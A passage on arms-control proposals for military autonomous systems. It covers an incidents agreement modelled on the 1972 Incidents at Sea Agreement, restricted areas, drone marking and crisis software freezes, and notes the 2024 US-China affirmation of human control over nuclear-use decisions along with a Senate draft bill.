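Rivals will not show each other their models, since an enemy with a copy can design camouflage to fool it. Most proposals therefore concern behaviour. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together and gave the two navies a regular way to discuss dangerous encounters. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, marking the systems so that others can recognise them, and exchanging information on how states test them.

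An incidents agreement seems the most useful for learning networks, because a state whose drone crosses a border after a faulty update needs a credible way to explain that it was an accident. That explanation will be less credible if the state has used it before. Restricted areas are easier to check, since radar can show whether a drone is inside one. Marking drones is a weaker measure, because engineers can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous overnight without changing how it looks.

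States could also agree to freeze the software of opposing forces during a crisis, so that neither side faces a rival whose behaviour has just changed. No one could verify the freeze from outside, and each side would have to leave known faults unfixed until it ended.

Nuclear weapons are the one area with some high-level agreement. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, whereas a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, a learned model could still help choose the targets in a plan that a president has a few minutes to approve.
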